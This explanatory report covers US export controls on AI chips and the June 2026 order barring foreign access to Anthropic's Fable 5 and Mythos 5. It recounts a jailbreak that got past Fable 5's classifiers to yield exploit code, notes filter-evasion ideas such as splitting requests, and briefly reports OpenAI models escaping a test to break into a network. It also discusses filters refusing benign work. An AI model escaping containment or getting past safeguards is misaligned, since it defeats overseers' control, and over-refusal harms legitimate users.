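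That announcement created a new gap, apparently by accident. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips even for their offices and subsidiaries in other countries. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and some exporters wondered whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing it too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, that the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports concern that Chinese companies may have meanwhile bought Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

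Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to an item in the same way as an export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The same month, BIS made it easier to sell H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve. On 12 November, senators were still writing to ask the Commerce Department to deal with remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

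### Megaspeed

By then the gap had become a public controversy because of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also suspect some of the chips themselves were passed on. These accusations are very different in law, because a genuinely Singaporean company could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers without a licence but could not send them the chips.

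The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that chips were being diverted. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, the Department of Commerce (2026) says it asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

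The case attracted wide attention in November 2026. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked whether officials had halted the investigation. The joint statement promises to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and does not accuse Nvidia of anything. On 24 November, 17 months after the inspection, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

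### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

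The rule makes permission to export a chip depend on who will use it remotely, much as the terms of sale for India's first Cray supercomputer restricted its users, but it does not declare remote use to be an export. The new section 744.24(a)(1) of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a place. BIS decides applications case by case.

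The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a middleman. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. An operator can't protect itself by refusing to ask, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly likely and deliberately ignoring the facts.

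Chips already abroad pose a harder legal problem. BIS relies on an existing definition, under which changing an item's use or user within a foreign country can count as a transfer. If a Malaysian operator stops renting its chips to local banks and rents enough of them to a Beijing company instead, it makes an "in-country transfer" and needs a licence, even though nobody has moved or bought the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

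Operators that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This is a stronger threat to a company that expects to buy newer chips every few years than to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. Operators may also be nervous about applying. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, many of which companies made when the advisory opinions were their best guide.

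The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. According to EconoTimes, operators must meet reporting and due diligence conditions to use the exemption. The exemption could be valuable to a company like ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, which runs enormous recommendation systems and also develops large language models. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. The Americans guarding the Cray in New Delhi had similar difficulty telling weather forecasts from missile design.

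The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and the four other countries with a high risk of diversion applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The exemption for companies with an American parent does not cover section 744.24, so these companies still need a licence to serve restricted customers on a large scale. The government also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

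BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights when it formally ended the rule. The US government now restricts renting chips to train a model but has no special control on exporting the resulting weights. A Chinese company that stays under the computing limit, or trains its model before the 90 days are up, can generally download the weights.

The text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The new name does not limit the rule to unusually powerful systems.

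### How much computing power is significant?

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. It applies to a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share work and data as a unified whole.

A company below that limit could still repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, but it would take longer. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have nearly the same TPP as H200s. Their combined TPP was about 32 million, well over the threshold. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. With 760 H200s working equally efficiently, it would take about five months.

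The rule is much more restrictive for larger models. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would need about ten years to complete 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's weight control. Training a model of that size requires a much larger cluster, and a company can't easily divide the work between unrelated data centres because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is easier to divide. A company could rent 700 chips from each of several independent operators and send some of its users to each, and the limit on linked data centres may not cover this. The rule will probably interfere more with training large models than with running them, although BIS says it wants to restrict both.

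### Who is the customer?

Enforcement depends mainly on operators finding out who their customers are. A Singapore company with a local director and a bank account may belong to a Beijing firm through two or three holding companies, or it may be independent but renting on the firm's behalf. The operator can ask for ownership records, but it has no police powers and loses business if it refuses the customer. Because the 2024 identification proposal did not become final under Biden, the cloud industry also had no established system of customer checks for the rule to build on.

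Even when the host government helps BIS inspect a data centre, as Singapore did at Megaspeed, inspectors who find every chip in its rack cannot tell from that who has been using them. Account records, payments and logs are more useful, but the operator keeps them. The Chinese government has condemned the controls as "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes, and countries that want Chinese investment may not be eager to help BIS.

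Renting is still easier to police than smuggling, because an operator can close a tenant's account. Training a large model also uses a lot of electricity over weeks or months, so there is time to notice it. These advantages matter only if operators want to comply. Larger operators have good reason to, because they risk losing future chip supplies.

President Trump seemed to want a much broader restriction. On 20 November he said that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes. The rule, however, allows such exports, with a licence where one is required. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus on the threshold and on how BIS will add up the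 computing power of linked sites.

### A Malaysian data centre, before and after

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor rents 2,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives. In all of them, nobody involved is on a US blacklist or doing military work.

| Activity | Before 19 November 2026 | Under the new rule |
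|---|---|---|
| The data centre imports H200s | No licence needed in practice | Licence needed, whoever its customers are |
| The subsidiary buys H200s itself | Licence needed, because its parent is in Beijing | Licence needed |
| The subsidiary rents 2,000 H200s | No licence needed | Licence needed; an existing arrangement has until 17 February 2027 |
| The subsidiary rents 700 H200s (11.1 million TPP) | No licence needed | No licence needed for the rental, unless linked sites bring the total above 12 million |
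| The subsidiary rents 2,000 H200s only for a recommender system | No licence needed | No licence needed for the rental, if the operator meets the conditions |
| The subsidiary sends the weights of its trained model to Beijing | BIS did not enforce its control on weights | No special control on weights |

Before the rule, the subsidiary needed permission to own the chips but could rent just as many without it. Renting them now requires permission too, and being based in Singapore does not exempt the subsidiary from either requirement. Moving the data centre from Malaysia to London would remove the licence requirement that applies to Malaysia, but the operator would still need a licence to rent 2,000 chips to the subsidiary.

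Moving the data centre to Virginia might avoid both requirements. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and an American company that installs chips at home does none of these. A Beijing company could then apparently rent chips in the United States that it could not rent in Malaysia. American authorities can investigate a data centre in Virginia far more easily, which partly justifies the difference. The abandoned control on model weights could have stopped the customer from taking a very large model back to China.

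The subsidiary could also stop renting chips and pay an American AI company for hosted access to a model. The new rule would probably not cover this, because it depends on how much computing power a data centre provides, and even a busy customer of a hosted model normally uses a small fraction of 760 H200s. The rule might cover a provider that devoted a larger foreign cluster to one Chinese customer, because it includes "indirect access". If the model ran in the United States, though, the provider would not have exported any chips.

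The reasoning in the advisory opinions also still seems to protect ordinary hosted access, because the customer receives answers and cannot download the model. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. The Beijing company may therefore be unable to rent enough chips to train a large model quickly, but may still be allowed under this rule to use a better model that an American company has already trained. The provider can still refuse, and Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025. The US government had taken a much broader view of its powers in June 2026, when it used an export control order to keep foreign nationals from using two hosted models.

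## What happened when the United States barred foreign nationals from two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to them without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department allowed some American organisations to regain access on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June.

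### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic had started in April with an earlier Mythos model so that defenders could find and repair flaws in their own software.

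Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said that at launch the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The company had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

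Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, and it was on public sale. At worst, a jailbreak could therefore give its users capabilities that Anthropic considered safe only for vetted defenders.

Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

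### The letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind the government had used to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip a year earlier. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

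According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, he listed four kinds of transaction: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It barred a French student in Boston, for example, but not an American classmate, and nothing in an ordinary account reliably distinguishes the two. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for all users.

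Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but the procedure is meant for exporters who know their buyers. Anthropic said it had deployed a commercial model to hundreds of millions of people. The Cato Institute quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had argued that export rules were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties".

### The two legal grounds

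Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach, or serve the purposes of, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

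In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan explains that the Commerce Department had fairly regularly sent letters like this one to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. He calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown agrees in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries had become a licence requirement for every foreigner. The firm does think that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services.

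One defence of such a broad order is that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons similarly when it requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. But the order left Americans in the United States free to use the models, so an officer could still recruit one to open an account.

The two provisions also differ in procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters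 did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer addresses section 744.22(b) but does not explain how the department could use section 4817 without the process the House members had cited.

### Weights, answers or any use at all

Lawyers also disagreed about what the order controlled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) sets out three possibilities: the model's weights, certain dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

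The weights fit export law most easily, because they are the technology itself and Anthropic could send them abroad as a file. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have applied to foreign employees with access, and Anthropic could have kept selling both products. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's letter names the models and does not single out their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

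A control on answers would rest on the legal definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The control list has included some hacking tools since the United States adopted its rules on intrusion software. If a model told a foreigner how to build one of those tools, the answer might be an export. On this theory, the order's validity depends on the models' safeguards, because if they work, foreigners receive no controlled answers and there is nothing to license. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, on the grounds that it did not trust the safeguards.

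Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections to this theory. First, Lutnick did not mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that the models might help someone build. Second, BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, which is a problem for a theory about answers the models have not yet written.

Anthropic understood the order to cover any use, and the wording supports that reading. But BIS had said for years, in the advisory opinions on remote computing, that using software on someone else's server was not an export. The Harvard essay also cites a 2016 rule under which something counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 to check a contract sees an answer but learns nothing about the model's weights, design or source code.

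Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to the model and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover the release of object code. The analogy is useful but not decisive, since distillation may well be easier than recovering source code. A stronger objection is that, because distillation takes so many queries, the risk could justify limits on heavy or suspicious users but hardly a ban on a Canadian who asks ten questions a day.

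The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software. This argument looks weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not download or share it.

In his next letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the "export" of Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Most of these organisations wanted to use the model, not hold its weights, so the exemption makes little sense unless his department counted use as an export. That is the broadest of the three readings and has the least support in earlier practice. Even the November rule on rented chips did not go that far.

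### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides trace the order to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable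 5 jailbreak*. Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Other officials gave somewhat different reasons. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that one official said on the day of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The order would then have been a way to buy time, and Anthropic could not have met the condition by repairing anything itself. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no evidence. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks if the models spread.

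Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models over such findings across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Neither this statement nor the company's later post mentions the request that Sacks says Amodei refused. A Lawfare column criticized Anthropic on this point for brushing off officials who came to it with a warning.

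To support its view, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic lists eight models that it tested on the single demonstration of an attack, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

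This is an argument from foreign availability. A foreigner barred from Fable 5 could get the same help from a Chinese model, so the order protected very little for those tasks. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its products back on sale, but others can check its claim fairly easily because it names the models.

However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from the model. It doesn't rule out that someone could extend their jailbreak to reach abilities that only Mythos 5 had. Anthropic itself said that testers would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It was relying on such attacks being expensive and on its monitoring catching them, while the administration evidently did not want to depend on either. The published evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this jailbreak was, but there is much less evidence on whether the safeguards were good enough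 for a model this capable.

Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, examined both the original safeguards and the revised ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had restricted a product whose protections its own specialists rated highly. This could be consistent, since even very strong safeguards may be too weak for the capabilities they guard, but it makes the lack of a published standard more awkward.

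### Was there another motive?

One of two other explanations that circulated was hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and Egan thought it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic.

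OpenAI's case counts against a purely personal explanation. On 26 June the company limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Still, a request is much milder than a worldwide licence requirement backed by criminal penalties. According to Sacks, Anthropic had also received a request first, so the two companies may have been treated differently partly because OpenAI agreed.

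The other explanation was possible Chinese access to the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that an organisation linked to China had already used Mythos. A later Semafor report, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), says officials worried about partners too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This explanation fits the letter's language about foreign intelligence better than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock.

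### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies, listed as "trusted partners", from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

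| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No users | No users |
| 26–30 June | No users | Listed US organisations, with their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| From 1 July | Open to the general public worldwide | Approved US organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed others |

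Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 from 26 June but had to wait for permission to use Fable 5. Officials could review the list of organisations that would get Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was for the general public, so they had to rely on its safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure does not apply to other techniques, and a persistent attacker might still succeed with this one. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts tend to be similar,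 so they are not fully independent, and they also give the company more opportunities to detect the attacker through its monitoring.

The remedy made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The remedy changed what all users could do with Fable 5, including Americans, although the order concerned foreign nationals.

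Refusals can hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. According to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), that company had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models refused too much of the work. The incident did not involve Fable 5's new classifier, but a broader filter can obstruct this kind of investigation.

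### Who lost access

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using their own employer's models. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, and some of them may have been useful in repairing the safeguards. Other American AI companies also employ many foreigners, and had reason to wonder whether their staff would be barred next.

Customers lost a tool that had been on sale for only three days but that some had already built into their work. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. While the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply. With such data, the company might be able to obey a similar order in future without shutting out Americans,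 which would make such an order easier to issue.

In early June, Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost access days later. The EU probably lost an offer of access rather than access itself, since an ENISA spokesperson had told reporters that "the conditions are still being agreed", according to The Next Web.

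The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how EU officials then had to negotiate with the White House over a product that a private company had been willing to provide. After about three months of negotiation, ENISA received Mythos 5 for defensive use only. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get, according to Techzine.

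Foreign defenders were worse off than American ones even during the partial return, because every organisation on Lutnick's list was American. Chatham House argues that excluding allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis, leaving the United States less prepared for one. Much of the software that Mythos 5 could help repair is used on both sides of the Atlantic, so a flaw that a German defender missed might also expose American users. At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced AI.

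Washington may not have intended to cut Europe off. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the focus on foreigners most likely came from the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. Officials who wanted a risky product off the market at once had an export law they could use, and such laws distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Foreign governments still learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

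The five senators feared that foreign customers would turn to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. That rise reflects what investors expected and does not show that customers switched. Eighteen days is also a short time to replace a supplier. Any lasting damage is more likely to appear in later contracts, as buyers arrange substitutes in case they are barred again.

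### The terms of withdrawal

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

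Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its intelligence on misuse before publishing it, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop voluntary standards for the industry. It began drafting a way to score the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this work extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it can be attributed to the order.

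Anthropic was not entirely free to choose its customers after the licence requirement ended. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. No export rule now required this, but the company had just seen that the government could quickly reimpose one.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it never had to defend its broad reading of "export". It also didn't say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify such an order, or why another model that could do the same tasks should stay on sale. The House members had asked on 18 June whether the department had tested all models against one standard. In August the senators were still asking how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a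 step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the order in July as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. He also told the House committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

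## What is new when the thing controlled is a person's access to a model's capability?

Anthropic was able to resume selling Fable 5 in July partly because it trained a filter to block one kind of request. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine had no similar way to stop its milling machines in Leningrad from cutting submarine propellers. The table compares hosted access to a model with other things governments have restricted.

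| What the buyer gets | Can the supplier take it back? | Can the supplier see what the buyer does with it? | What a rule can specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine or chip | No, but it can withhold parts and newer models | Rarely | Performance, quantity, buyer |
| A file or document | No | No | Subject, recipient |
| Teaching by an expert | Not what the buyer has already learned | Only while the teaching lasts | Subject, nationality of the learner |
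| Rented computing power | Yes | Partly, from accounts and logs | Amount of computing, ownership of the customer |
| Hosted access to a model | Yes, except for answers already given | Yes, one request at a time | Model, user, kind of request |

### Switching a customer off

The provider of a hosted model can stop serving a customer at any moment. The closest precedent is the public GPS signal, which the US military could degrade or restore for the whole world. AI providers have finer control, because they can close one account or block one request.

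Cutting off access to a model differs from cutting off a GPS signal because users keep the answers the model has already given them. A pilot who loses the signal needs a new position within seconds, but someone who used a model to find flaws in a bank's software still has the list after the provider closes the account.

Governments can also try restrictions more readily when access is easy to withdraw. American officials spent two years getting 16 IBM computers out of a Russian weapons laboratory, whereas the Commerce Department cut off access to two AI models in one evening and allowed it again 18 days later. Officials who can reverse a decision so easily may act on weaker evidence, and their mistakes harm customers. Okhodjaev, who writes about institutions that depend on foreign AI, uses the term "reversibility gap" for the difference between being formally able to switch a system off and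 being able to manage without it.

### Drawing the line request by request

An export licensing officer usually assesses a product and a buyer. An AI provider also has to assess each request, because the same model can help one person repair a payroll program and another break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them.

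Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes breaking into systems and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this every day with the owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
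- Benign uses include debugging, installing security updates and analysing logs.

Anthropic wants its filters to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, as a "safety margin".

DNA screening is the closest precedent, since a synthesis company also examines each order and may ask who placed it. Software can compare the sequence of letters in a DNA order with a list of known pathogens, but nobody can make an equivalent list of dangerous requests in ordinary language. A user can also split a dangerous job into parts that look harmless. The American staff who guarded India's first Cray supercomputer had a similar problem with disguised programs, but they watched only one machine.

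### A million false alarms

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore stops

100 × 0.99 = 99 harmful requests, and

99,999,900 × 0.01 = 999,999 harmless requests.

Only about one flagged request in 10,000 is harmful. Spending a minute on each flag would take reviewers about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for nine people. By comparison, BIS received 1,056 applications for deemed export licences in all of fiscal year 2007.

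If the provider made the filter less sensitive, it might catch only 90 of the harmful requests but flag just 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The original, stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests and 990,000 more harmless ones, which is 110,000 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request stopped. That is far too many if the harmful requests are for clumsy scam emails, but it may be acceptable if a single request could help someone shut down a hospital's computers.

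Users of Fable 5 noticed the false alarms, even though a less capable model answers the flagged requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company has since adjusted its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. Its cybersecurity filter, however, became stricter after the June order.

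### Checking who is asking

When the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, the provider can consider who sent it. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for such users. Individual applicants go through an identity check that includes government identification. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware passkey, a physical device that proves they hold the account. Members who don't set one up go back to ordinary access.

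The FBI's checks on people who work with anthrax are a close precedent because they also approve named individuals. But a laboratory keeps the pathogen in a room where colleagues can see who comes and goes. A passkey makes a model account harder to steal, but the owner can still log in and let someone else use it. Neither system is very good at detecting an approved person who turns to crime, as the FBI believes an army scientist did in 2001.

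Nationality is harder to check than identity, because many people use a model without having an account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that companies may have to control indirect access through internal tools, programming software and autonomous agents. A sales program in Chicago might send every customer's email to Fable 5 and show the model's reply to a colleague in Toronto. The software would make this disclosure automatically, whereas a professor subject to the deemed export rule at least knows when he is about to explain something to a student. The firm advises companies to trace all these connections and record when they cut off access and which model they used instead.

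The provider and its customers are responsible for these checks, because a user's access to a hosted model doesn't pass through customs. Banks have similar duties to identify customers and report suspicious payments, but they don't normally have to judge the meaning of what their customers write.

### Access in tiers

Toby Shevlane set out the general approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people use an AI system through an interface that the developer controls, instead of releasing the system. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Users can use the system without getting the information they would need to copy it.

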